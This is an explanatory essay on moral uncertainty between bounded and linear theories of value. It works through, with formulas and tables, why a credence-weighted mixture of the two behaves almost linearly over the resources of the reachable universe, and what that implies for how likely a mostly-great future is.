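# Why credence-weighted mixtures of bounded and linear value behave linearly at cosmic scale

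## Bounded value, linear value and divided credence

An axiology is a theory of how good or bad whole outcomes are, where an outcome can be as large as the entire future of a civilisation. One thing axiologies disagree about is what happens to value as a civilisation grows. On a linear theory, the most value anyone can achieve grows in proportion to the resources they use, so twice the resources can always do twice the good. On a bounded theory there is an amount of value that no outcome can exceed, and a civilisation already near that ceiling gains next to nothing by growing further. (Some bounded theories also have a floor, a degree of badness that no outcome can fall below.)

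Someone unsure whether a bounded or a linear theory of value is right might average the two, weighting each by how likely it seems. The average is a compromise over small amounts of resources, but over the resources of the whole reachable universe it is close to the linear theory. This holds even if the person thinks the linear theory unlikely, unless they choose a common scale for the two theories that prevents it.

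### Common-sense utopia

The disagreement is easiest to see in common-sense utopia, a future described in *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that harms nobody else, and they have many cultures and groups to choose from. Bargaining has replaced war, science still advances without endangering the world, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals suffer very little. This future is modest only in size, since it never extends beyond our solar system.

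On a linear theory, how close that comes to the best future humanity could achieve depends on how much else there is to use, whereas the intuitive answer is probably "quite close". There is a great deal more to use. Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, given the accelerating expansion of space, anything leaving Earth today could only ever affect a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Gott and colleagues had earlier estimated in *A Map of the Universe* that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, which is inside the same range. The usual round figure is 10^22.

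That figure is an upper limit for travellers at the speed of light, and it assumes the standard cosmological model. Ord points out that ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. But a thousandth of 10^22 is still 10^19, so the comparison with a single solar system hardly changes.

So on a linear theory, common-sense utopia is worth about one part in 10^22 of the best that humanity could do. Even this is generous, because Earth intercepts roughly half a billionth of the Sun's light, and a hundred billion people would leave most of the solar system's energy unused. "Resources" here means all the matter, energy, space and time a civilisation could use. Time counts because a society tied to the Sun has perhaps five billion years left, while the smallest stars elsewhere will burn for trillions.

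MacAskill restated the fraction as a choice in the *Existential Choices Symposium*, a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 March 2025. One option is common-sense utopia for certain. The other is a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction but has a 1 in 10^22 chance of producing an ideal society spread across all the stars. If common-sense utopia is worth less than one part in 10^22 of the best future, the gamble is the better option. MacAskill found that wild, and wrote that it seemed to him the most problematic of all the issues facing classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing.

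When asked whether the trouble was only with minuscule probabilities, MacAskill said he thought not. He would still find it problematic to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. But he said that views on which value tails off are also badly flawed, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

### What "twice as good" means

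It isn't obvious what a phrase like "one part in 10^22 as good" could mean, since nobody has a gauge for the goodness of futures. MacAskill's gamble contains the standard answer, which the Forethought essay spells out. Set the value of extinction at zero. Then future A is twice as good as future B if a 50-50 chance of A or extinction is exactly as good as B for sure. More generally, give the best feasible future the value 1. Any future F between that and extinction then has the value q, where q is the probability that makes these two prospects equally good:

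- F for certain;
- the best feasible future with probability q, and extinction with probability 1 − q.

For this to yield consistent numbers, the ranking of prospects has to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive. Small enough changes in probability must not upset a strict preference (continuity), and mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it (independence). Some moral views fail these conditions, for instance because they leave certain outcomes incomparable, and are not covered here. The numbers represent only which prospect is better, so a person can hold that a gamble is better and also that it would be wrong to impose it on everyone else.

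Under this definition, whether value is bounded or linear is a question about gambles, so two people can agree on how to rank all sure outcomes and still disagree about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a total utilitarian who accepts expected utility theory doesn't have to hold that twice the welfare has twice the utility. Their utility function can be any function that rises with total welfare, including one that flattens out.

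To give a simple example of a bounded theory and a linear one, let x be the amount of resources, in units of one solar system put to its best use, and suppose that total wellbeing is proportional to x.

- Linear theory: value is total wellbeing, so L(x) = x.
- Bounded theory: value is total wellbeing passed through a function with a ceiling, for instance B(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

Both functions always rise, so on both theories more happy people are better than fewer. On the bounded theory, however, the first solar system yields 0.63 of all possible value, and the first five yield 0.993. The other 10^22 or so together add the remaining 0.007. The assumption most favourable to common-sense utopia is that it counts as one full unit. A 10% chance of something twenty times as large is then worth 2 on the linear theory, twice as much as the sure thing. On the bounded theory, the gamble is worth about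 0.1 and the sure thing 0.63, so the sure thing is much better, as MacAskill felt it should be.

A linear theory needs value to be strictly proportional to resources only at large scales. A small settlement may get more or less value out of an acre than a city does, but very large regions of the universe are much alike. Linear theories also include more than total utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism is indifferent to numbers as such, but it is also linear if even one possible being could turn resources into wellbeing at a constant rate without limit. The highest achievable average would then rise in proportion to resources, though more slowly than value does under total utilitarianism.

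### Fussy and easygoing theories

This matters in practice for judging how likely a very good future is. The Forethought essay defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has at least half that value, with extinction set at zero. Half is a convenient threshold for asking how many of the likely futures are mostly great. It has no special moral significance, since going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible future's value is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

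Few possible futures are mostly great on a fussy theory, while many are on an easygoing one. The essay defines fussiness using a reasonable probability distribution over how the future might go, given that humanity survives and that people make no more serious effort than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The less probable mostly-great futures are on this distribution, the fussier the theory. The essay gives a probability below 1% as an example of "very unlikely".

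The two example theories differ greatly in how large a future must be to count as mostly great. The linear theory requires the equivalent of 5 × 10^21 solar systems, all put to their best use. A flourishing society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve, on the linear theory, about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. On the bounded theory, 0.7 of a solar system is enough. A large future can still go wrong in other ways, so a low upper bound on value doesn't by itself make a theory easygoing.

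### Why credence might be divided

Common-sense utopia favours the bounded theory, but bounded theories have awkward implications for other gambles, so there is still reason to divide credence. In the example above, five solar systems yield 0.993 of the ceiling, so on the bounded theory any given chance of a flourishing civilisation of that size is better than a 1% smaller chance of one that fills the reachable universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form: if the value of saving lives is bounded, there is some number of lives such that saving that many with probability p is better than saving any finite number, however large, with probability 0.99p. The entry also raises the question of whether saving C's life counts for less because someone has already saved A and B. Diminishing returns are easy to believe in for money or comfort going to one person, but it is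 much harder to say why the tenth billion happy people should matter less than the first.

Unbounded value, however, has formal problems beyond the oddness of particular gambles. If value has no upper limit, then under minimal further assumptions some prospect is better than every one of its own possible outcomes. Someone who accepts such rankings will sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another available series, and will sometimes give something up to avoid information. Neither theory seems secure enough to rule out the other, so it seems reasonable to give each some credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1). If p is the credence in the linear theory and these are the only two theories considered, the credence in the bounded theory is 1 − p.

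### The expected-value rule

How should a person with divided credence evaluate a future? The leading proposal copies what decision theory recommends for ordinary uncertainty about facts: take the value of the option on each theory, multiply by one's credence in that theory, and add. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this for moral theories in general under the name of maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, defends it for axiologies in particular, which is the case that matters here. Applied to the two theories above, it gives a mixture:

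V(x) = (1 − p) · B(x) + p · k · L(x)

The factor k is an exchange rate, which converts units of value on the linear theory into units on the bounded one.

If either theory is correct, V, the average of the two, is false as an account of value. Riedener uses an example to explain how V can still be the right guide. For all anyone knows, a pill either relieves a mild pain or kills. Suppose it is in fact a painkiller. Giving it is better in the sense that it will only do good, but clearly worse in the sense that it risks a death to cure a slight pain. V describes betterness in this second sense, with uncertainty about value in place of uncertainty about the pill.

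People adopt the rule mainly because it takes into account how much is at stake as well as how probable it is. MacAskill and colleagues describe a decision-maker, Susan, who thinks there is a 50% chance that chimpanzee welfare matters morally. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. A second is extremely wrong if it doesn't matter and permissible if it does. A third is slightly wrong either way. The third option seems right for Susan, even though she can be certain that it is slightly wrong. No rule that requires her to follow a single theory can recommend it.

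They also argue that there is no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from other uncertainty. Even if moral truths, unlike the fall of a coin, could not have been otherwise, we can still assign them probabilities, as we can with the thousandth digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. Riedener makes a more formal case for the rule, showing that it follows if the ranking of options under uncertainty obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition (roughly, that the overall ranking respects whatever all the theories agree on).

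The simplest rival is to follow the theory one finds most likely and ignore the rest. Its verdicts depend on how one counts theories: a person with 20% credence in the linear theory and 80% split evenly among ten bounded theories with different ceilings would have to follow the linear theory. Another rival has imaginary representatives of the theories bargain, with influence in proportion to credence. Each can concede where its theory has little at stake in return for concessions elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Weatherson and Harman among those who hold that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, not on their credences in moral theories.

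A drawback of the expected-value rule is that it depends on the factor k. Gambles fix only the relative value of outcomes within a theory. If every value in the linear theory is multiplied by a thousand, it recommends exactly the same gambles, so under the definition of value it is the same theory, yet its contribution to the mixture is a thousand times larger. Credences can't determine k, because they measure how likely a theory is, not how much one of its units is worth in the units of another. Some philosophers conclude that no such comparison is possible and that the rule therefore fails. Riedener's theorem assumes that the axiologies are precisely comparable, so anyone who uses the mixture has to supply an exchange rate, and the results depend a good deal on which one they choose.

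## The mixture worked through with numbers

An exchange rate is easiest to choose where the two theories already agree, and the example theories nearly agree about small amounts. A tenth of a solar system is worth 0.1 on the linear theory and 0.095 on the bounded one, and a hundredth is worth 0.01 and 0.00995. Setting k = 1 preserves this agreement, so the first happy lives count for the same on both theories, which differ only about the later ones. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes this way of fixing a scale. If two theories agree about the relative size of every value difference within some significant set of options, that may be a reason to treat a unit of value on one as equal to a unit on the other. Some other values of k would reverse the result, but k = 1 is a natural place to start.

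The mixture is then

V(x) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−x)) + px

where x is still the number of solar systems put to their best use. The bounded part is an example of what *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on priorities for people who take a long-term view, calls bounded total utilitarianism. Both parts of the formula rise with x, so V does too, and people with different credences will disagree only about gambles.

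### The slope of the mixture

The slope of V at x is the value, per solar system, of a little more resources to a civilisation that already has x:

V′(x) = (1 − p)e^(−x) + p

With no resources, the slope is 1 whatever the credence. As x grows, the bounded theory's contribution to the slope shrinks towards zero while the linear theory's contribution stays at p, so the slope falls towards p without reaching it.

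V is concave everywhere because its second derivative, −(1 − p)e^(−x), is negative for every x. Each solar system therefore adds slightly less value than the one before, even at the scale of 10^22. V still grows without limit, even if 99% of the credence is in a theory on which value has a ceiling, because its slope is always greater than p. V(x) is therefore always greater than px, which has no upper bound.

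"Concave when small, linear when large" is a convenient shorthand for this shape, though V never becomes exactly linear. It runs above the line px, and the gap between them never exceeds 1 − p. Here are its values for someone with 1% credence in the linear theory:

| Resources x (solar systems) | Bounded term | Linear term | V(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.906 |
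| 1 | 0.626 | 0.010 | 0.636 | 0.374 |
| 4.6 | 0.980 | 0.046 | 1.026 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 1.090 | 0.010 |
| 99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.980 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 10 | 10.99 | 0.010 |
| 10^22 | 0.990 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 0.010 |

If common-sense utopia again counts as one full unit, it is worth 0.64, almost all of which comes from the bounded theory. By ten solar systems the slope is within half a percent of its limit, and from there on V is practically a straight line.

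At small scales the mixture fits the intuitions that make bounded theories attractive. At p = 1%, MacAskill's 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times the size of common-sense utopia is worth a tenth of V(20), or 0.12, far less than the 0.64 for common-sense utopia. So a person can give the linear theory some credence and still agree with MacAskill that guaranteed common-sense utopia is better. But once the prize exceeds about 540 solar systems, a 10% chance of it is better than the guarantee. On the bounded theory alone, no prize would be large enough, since a tenth of the ceiling is only 0.1.

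### Two crossovers

If p is small, the linear term starts out much smaller than the bounded term. It could be said to overtake the bounded term at either of two points, which can be very far apart.

The marginal crossover is the level of resources at which a little more adds equally to both terms. It is where (1 − p)e^(−x) = p, which gives

x = ln((1 − p)/p)

The total crossover is the level at which the two terms are equal in size, so that (1 − p)(1 − e^(−x)) = px. This equation has no equally tidy solution, but for credences of 10% or less the bounded theory has all but reached its ceiling by then, and e^(−x) is small enough to ignore. That leaves

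x ≈ (1 − p)/p

(If p is one half or more, there is nothing to overtake, because the linear term is ahead from the start.)

| Credence p in the linear theory | Marginal crossover (solar systems) | Total crossover (solar systems) | Linear term at R = 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 9 | 10^21 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 10^20 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1 million | 10^16 |
| 10^−22 | 51 | 10^22 | 1 |

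The marginal crossover barely moves as p shrinks, because each additional solar system divides the bounded theory's slope by e, or about 2.7. If p is ten times smaller, the bounded slope has to fall by another factor of ten before it drops below the linear one, which takes only 2.3 more solar systems. The total crossover moves much more, because the linear term grows by only p for each solar system and has to add up to nearly 1. If p is ten times smaller, that takes ten times as many solar systems. Cutting the credence from 1% to one in a million adds about nine solar systems to the marginal crossover and multiplies the total crossover by ten thousand.

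Between the two crossovers, the linear theory supplies most of the value of an additional solar system, while the bounded theory still supplies most of the value achieved so far. At p = 1%, this range runs from 4.6 to 99 solar systems. Which theory the mixture follows there depends on whether extinction is a possible outcome. For example, a civilisation that can have fifty solar systems for certain might consider two alternatives.

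- An even chance of thirty or eighty. The average is 55, so this is better on the linear theory. The mixture agrees, since the gamble is worth 1.54 and the sure fifty 1.49. On the bounded theory the sure fifty is better, but only by about 5 × 10^−14, because all three futures are so close to the ceiling.
- An even chance of 110 or extinction. The average is again 55, so this too is better on the linear theory. But the mixture now favours the sure fifty, at 1.49 against 1.05, because extinction would forfeit everything the bounded theory contributes.

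So the marginal crossover is the relevant one for comparing futures that are all fairly large, and the total crossover matters more when the alternative is to have nothing. Even then, the mixture doesn't switch to the linear theory's ranking exactly at 99 solar systems. If a gamble is only slightly better than the sure amount on the linear theory, the switch happens at a larger size. For example, an even chance of 2.2x solar systems or extinction is better than x for sure only when x passes about 495.

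### At the scale of the reachable universe

V is unbounded, but R, the total resources we could ever reach, is finite. Whether R lies beyond the total crossover therefore matters more than what happens as x goes to infinity.

With R = 10^22, the linear term is larger than the bounded term for almost any credence a person might have. The linear term at R is p × 10^22, where p is the credence in the linear theory, and the bounded term is 1 − p. The linear term is smaller only if p is below about 10^−22, which is roughly the probability of correctly calling 73 tosses of a fair coin in a row. Even someone who thinks the linear theory is very probably false is unlikely to have a credence that low.

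At p = 1%, V(1) is 0.64 and V(R) is about 10^20. Although the bounded theory has 99% of the credence, it contributes only 0.99 to V(R), while the linear theory contributes 10^20.

The exact size of R makes little difference. With the 2 × 10^21 stars of *A Map of the Universe*, the threshold credence is 5 × 10^−22, and with the 10^19 solar systems within reach of slower ships it is 10^−19. A civilisation that never left the Milky Way would have about 200 billion stars, but the linear term would still be larger at any credence above about one in 200 billion. R also shrinks over time. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut us off from everything outside the Local Group, which consists of our own galaxy and 54 others held together by gravity. Even a civilisation that waited that long would have at least one galaxy available.

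The expected-value rule is known to let a theory with low credence settle a decision, but the stakes here are unusually large. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, illustrate the rule with a person deciding whether to eat meat. Eating it gives the person 10 units of wellbeing and takes 100 from the animal. On a theory that ignores animals, eating meat is worth 10, and on a theory that counts them equally it is worth −90. With 20% credence in the theory that counts animals, the average is −10, so the person should abstain. That theory settles the decision only because 20% is above the threshold of 10%. The threshold is fixed because the stakes on the two theories stay in a ratio of nine to one. In the mixture of bounded and linear value, that ratio grows with x, so the credence the linear theory needs to settle the decision shrinks.

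### Other bounded functions

None of this depends on the particular function 1 − e^(−x). Let B be any bounded function at all, never greater than some number M in size, and let the linear term be wx, where w is any positive number. (In the earlier notation, w = pk.) The mixture is

V(x) = (1 − p)B(x) + wx

and it can never differ from wx by more than (1 − p)M. That gap is fixed while wx keeps growing, so V(x)/x approaches w. Once x exceeds (1 − p)M/w, the linear term is the larger. The argument doesn't require B to be smooth or concave, or even to rise as x rises. B can also be an average over several bounded theories, because the average of a finite number of bounded functions is itself bounded. Splitting the 99% among ten theories with ten different ceilings makes no difference to the limit.

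A higher ceiling raises the crossover in proportion. Suppose the bounded theory is linear up to roughly the scale of the Milky Way and then levels off, so that M is 2 × 10^11. With k = 1 and p = 1%, the total crossover is at about 2 × 10^13 solar systems, which is only about two billionths of R.

The marginal crossover does depend on the shape of the bounded function. The simplest shape is a hard cap, where value rises in proportion to resources up to a limit and then stays constant. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, uses an example like this to suggest why unbounded views should dominate bounded ones. Someone who wants as many apples as possible is unsure whether the number that can be created is unlimited or capped at 100 trillion, and so cares mostly about the possibility that it is unlimited. The table compares a hard cap with three smoother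 functions, including tanh, the example given in *Beyond Existential Risk*. All four have an initial slope of 1 and a ceiling of 1.

| Bounded function B(x) | Marginal crossover, p = 1% | Marginal crossover, p = one in a million | Total crossover, p = 1% | Total crossover, p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap: x up to 1, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 1 million |
| tanh(x) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 99 | 1 million |
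| 1 − e^(−x) | 4.6 | 13.8 | 99 | 1 million |
| x/(1 + x) | 8.9 | 1,000 | 98 | 1 million |

The total crossover is nearly the same for all these bounded functions, because it depends on the height of the ceiling and hardly at all on how the function reaches it. The marginal crossover varies a great deal. With a hard cap, it doesn't depend on p at all (as long as p is below one half), since the bounded slope drops to zero as soon as the function reaches the cap. With x/(1 + x), which approaches its ceiling much more slowly, it grows like the square root of 1/p. So the marginal crossover barely moves for fast-saturating functions like the exponential, but not for bounded theories in general. If B is concave and starts from zero, though, the marginal crossover can't come after the total one. The latest solar system never adds more to B than the average solar system so far, so B's slope must fall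 to the linear slope by the time B's average does.

### The premises

The derivation uses four premises:

- the credence in the linear theory is greater than zero;
- the exchange rate between the theories is fixed, and in particular doesn't depend on how many resources there are;
- the overall value of a future is the sum of its values on the two theories, each weighted by credence;
- there are enough resources to get past the crossover.

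If the available resources were insufficient, the result would still be true of the function V but would have no practical importance. The resources are sufficient when pkR is greater than (1 − p)M, so the threshold depends on the other quantities too. A small credence p, a small exchange rate k or a small universe (low R) can each keep the linear term small. With k = 1 and M = 1, only an extreme value of p or R does so.

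The requirement that the exchange rate k be fixed is easy to overlook, because k drops out of the formula when it equals 1. Greaves and Ord attach the same condition to a closely related result about population size, which holds for any way of comparing the theories as long as the scaling doesn't vary with population size. If k were instead always set at 1/R, the linear term could never contribute more than p, however large the universe was. At p = 1%, V(R) would be 1 instead of 10^20, and common-sense utopia would be worth 0.63 of V(R).

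The apple example avoids this problem only because an apple is the same thing whether or not the number of apples has a limit. In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor objects that value is different, because there is no reason to suppose that theories share a scale on which their values could be counted together. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs no common unit, only judgements that one outcome is better, if one theory is true, than another outcome would be if the other theory were true. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because each such judgement already compares value across theories, and anyone who makes enough of them has in effect chosen a value for k.

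A theorem supports the premise about adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result about how a group's preferences must relate to those of its members, and Hänni and Popper apply it with moral theories in place of the members. They assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a Pareto condition, much as Riedener does. These assumptions imply that overall value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the values on each theory, with fixed, non-negative weights.

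The theorem doesn't show that the weights are credences, but this doesn't affect the result, since any positive w has the same effect in the limit. A more serious gap is that the theorem allows weights of zero. As Hänni and Popper note, a person who follows only their favourite theory satisfies every condition, with a weight of 1 on that theory and 0 on the rest. So the theorem supports taking a weighted sum, but it can't show that a theory with 1% credence must count for something. That requires the expected-value rule, which turns any positive credence into a positive weight.

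Bargaining between theories shows what happens without this kind of adding. In the version Hänni and Popper examine, named after the mathematician John Nash, each theory's gain over what it would get if talks broke down is raised to the power of the credence in that theory. The best option is the one that makes the product of these numbers largest. Suppose that one option is worth R on the linear theory and nothing on the bounded one, while another is worth 1 on the bounded theory and nothing on the linear one. If talks break down, both theories get nothing. The person can also choose a lottery that gives the linear theory's option with probability q and the bounded theory's option otherwise. The quantity to maximise is then

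(qR)^p · (1 − q)^(1 − p)

R multiplies this by the same factor, R^p, whatever q is, so the best q is always p, regardless of R. At p = 1%, the linear theory's option gets a 1% chance whether R is ten solar systems or 10^22. Under the expected-value rule with k = 1, its chance would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Hänni and Popper count this insensitivity as a defect. In their example, two theories with equal credence each have a favourite option worth 1, and bargaining leads to the same choice as adding their values with equal weights. If one theory's favourite option becomes worth 2, bargaining leads to a choice that matches a weighted sum only if that theory's weight is half the other's. No single set of weights accounts for both choices, so they can't both maximise one overall value function. Someone who wants to keep the linear theory from dominating at large scales might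 see this insensitivity as the main attraction of bargaining, but they would have to accept that no fixed weighting of the theories accounts for all their choices.

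## From unlimited growth to a narrow target

Mostly-great futures can be common even under a value function that grows without limit, because each future is compared with the best feasible one, which has finite resources. If fifty solar systems were within reach, the mixture at p = 1% would give the best feasible future a value of 1.49, and a civilisation could achieve half of that with 1.34 solar systems. The target is narrow only if a mostly-great future needs a large share of a very large universe, or has to use its resources far better than people would by default. Even then, such futures are unlikely only if nobody manages to steer towards them.

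### How much a mostly-great future needs

Suppose that the best feasible future puts all R solar systems to their best use. Its value on the mixture is then (1 − p) + pR. The bounded theory is practically at its ceiling after ten solar systems, so any larger future is worth very nearly (1 − p) + px. To be mostly great, it needs at least half the value of the best:

(1 − p) + px ≥ ½ · [(1 − p) + pR]

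This rearranges to

x ≥ R/2 − (1 − p)/(2p)

On the linear theory alone, the threshold would be R/2. Credence in the bounded theory lowers it by half the total crossover. If p, the credence in the linear theory, is 1%, the reduction is 49.5 solar systems out of 5 × 10^21. If p is one in a million, the reduction is 500,000 solar systems, or one part in 10^16 of the threshold. The threshold falls to R/4 only if p is about 2 × 10^−22.

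In a smaller universe the bounded theory would make much more difference. Here are the thresholds at p = 1%:

| Reachable resources R (solar systems) | Value of the best feasible future | Solar systems needed for half of it | Share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 50 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 3% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 200 | 2.99 | 50.5 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 450.5 | 45% |
| 10^22 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^21 | 50% |

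The jump comes just after the total crossover of 99 solar systems. A future that satisfies the bounded theory and adds almost nothing on the linear one is worth about 1 − p. This is at least half of (1 − p) + pR only if pR is at most 1 − p, that is, if R is at most the total crossover. Below that size, a civilisation can stop at a few solar systems and still have a mostly-great future. Above it, every two solar systems added to R raise the threshold for a mostly-great future by one.

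The definition's use of one half matters little. Even a future with 1% of the best feasible value would need about 10^20 solar systems, or 200 million galaxies' worth. The assumption that the best feasible future uses all of R matters a bit more, since that future is defined only as the one at the 99.99th percentile. If it used just a tenth of R, the threshold would fall to a twentieth of R, which is still 5 × 10^20 solar systems.

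### How well it must use them

So far x has counted solar systems put to their best use. If a civilisation occupies y solar systems and gets, on average, a fraction e of the value it could get from each, then x = ey. At e = 1/1,000, a civilisation needs about 700 solar systems under the bounded theory instead of 0.7, which is still a trivial share of the universe. Under the linear theory, even a civilisation that fills the reachable universe has a mostly great future only if e is at least about one half, because it cannot expand further to make up for a lower e.

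The Forethought essay argues that e would probably be much lower than that by default, because value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are also distributed this way. On a linear theory, large regions also contribute to value independently of one another, so the best future repeats a single best arrangement of matter and energy as often as possible. That arrangement might be as big as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. There are astronomically many alternatives, and according to the essay it is very plausible that only a small fraction of them would be even half as good for the same resources.

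Multiplication is one way to get such a distribution. In the essay's toy model, a future has five independent features, each a random number between 0 and 1, and its value is their product. The average value is about 0.03, and the 75th percentile is only 0.034. The 99.99th percentile is 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that. But this result depends on each feature varying over the whole range. If all five fell between 0.8 and 1, most futures would be mostly great.

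More direct evidence comes from people's reports of their own experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, that is a ratio of about sixty million to one. The Forethought essay says both remarks are probably exaggerated, but points out that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that minds built differently might be capable of much more.

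Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to put numbers on such differences. They suspect that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they ran a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got 97 usable responses. They asked people to recall their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains, and to estimate how many times more intense the top one in each pair was. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. Six or seven such doublings would span a factor of a hundred. The pleasure ratios also fitted simulations with a fat-tailed distribution of experiences better than simulations with a normal one.

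This is weak evidence even about human experience. About a dozen respondents gave their second most intense experience a higher score, on a scale from 0 to 10, than their most intense one. Among those who scored the two consistently, nearly nine in ten described a larger ratio than their scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze a wide range of extreme experiences into the top of the scale, but they accept that some respondents may have exaggerated. A factor of two between someone's best and second-best memories also gives little basis for estimating what the best use of a solar system would be worth.

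### The thousandfold test

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, goes over much of the same evidence and is less convinced by it. The claim at issue there is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that any future without them is close to worthless. The paper makes this precise with a probability distribution over how efficiently future people will use resources, given no extinction in the near term. It compares two averages:

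- the average efficiency of all uses with positive value, leaving out any that reach 90% of the 99.9th percentile;
- the average efficiency of the uses that reach at least 90% of the very best.

The claim is true if the average for ordinary uses is less than a thousandth of the average for near-best ones.

The distribution covers only the likely uses of matter, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless is a poor guide to what people will do. Nearly every arrangement also fails to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. The result also depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is and where it ends, so knowing that the tail is heavy isn't enough. If value comes from conscious experience, and experience from computation, then physical limits on computation also limit how much value a given amount of matter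 and energy can produce.

Some evidence from psychology counts against a thousandfold gap. Under a Weber–Fechner law, the felt intensity of a light or a sound grows with the logarithm of its physical intensity, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. If pleasure works this way, ever larger inputs bring only modest gains. Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law*, tested the related Weber's law, on which the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the starting intensity, in undergraduates without depression. Pleasant feelings followed the law when participants were asked about positive feelings, but not when they were asked about negative ones. PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, an article on the pair's earlier study, notes that pictures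 can induce only a limited range of emotional intensity, which makes the results a poor guide to ecstasy. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that pleasure could be logarithmic within each kind of experience and still differ enormously between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is many times better than eating ice cream.

Gambles are a more direct test. One gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years with no net wellbeing. The alternative is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life. The gamble would be better if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your best moments. On roughly the same condition, three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years would also beat the guaranteed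 ten years. To MacAskill and Assadi, the guaranteed ten years seem better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. In their straw polls, people also generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of maximally good experiences, though an aversion to dying may explain that.

All these intuitions come from creatures who have never had the experiences they are judging. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its reproductive prospects within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time, which would explain why terrible pain is so much easier to induce than rapture. Beings designed differently might have joys as intense as our worst pains. The comparison is even harder under other theories of wellbeing, since it is unclear how anyone would establish whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand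 times better than enjoying a sunset. The paper takes no position on the thousandfold claim, which seems right on this evidence.

However, the target can be narrow without anything like a thousandfold gap between the best use of resources and the rest. Suppose a civilisation fills the universe, puts a share a of its resources to the best use, and gets a fraction r of the best value from the rest. Its future is mostly great if a + (1 − a)r is at least one half. If r is a thousandth, a must be about 50%. If r is a tenth, a must still be 44%, and it drops to zero only when r reaches one half. In the toy model with five features, the 99.99th-percentile future is only about twenty times as good as the average one, yet fewer than 1% of futures are mostly great. So someone can reject the thousandfold claim and still think the target is narrow. To decide, they need to know whether likely uses of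 resources would be at least half as good as the best, and intuitions about thousand-to-one gambles barely help with that.

The Forethought essay adds that even a modest chance that the distribution is fat-tailed makes the expected distribution fat-tailed. *Beyond Existential Risk* identifies a problem with averaging over views in this way. Someone unsure whether the best use is ten or a thousand times as good as ordinary uses should also consider a hundred thousand times, and so on. If ordinary uses have the same value on all these views, and credence falls by less than a factor of a hundred each time the ratio rises by a factor of a hundred, each further view adds more to the expected value of the best use than the one before, so that expected value is infinite. The paper concludes that this averaging probably gives too much weight to extreme views.

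### If only scale matters

If ordinary uses of resources are instead about 80% as good as the best, a civilisation would have to occupy at least 62.5% of the reachable universe to have a mostly-great future. Common-sense utopia would still fall short by a factor of about 5 × 10^21. But the target would be narrow only if expansion on that scale were unlikely, and according to the Forethought essay, widespread settlement beyond the solar system is feasible and even likely, provided humanity survives.

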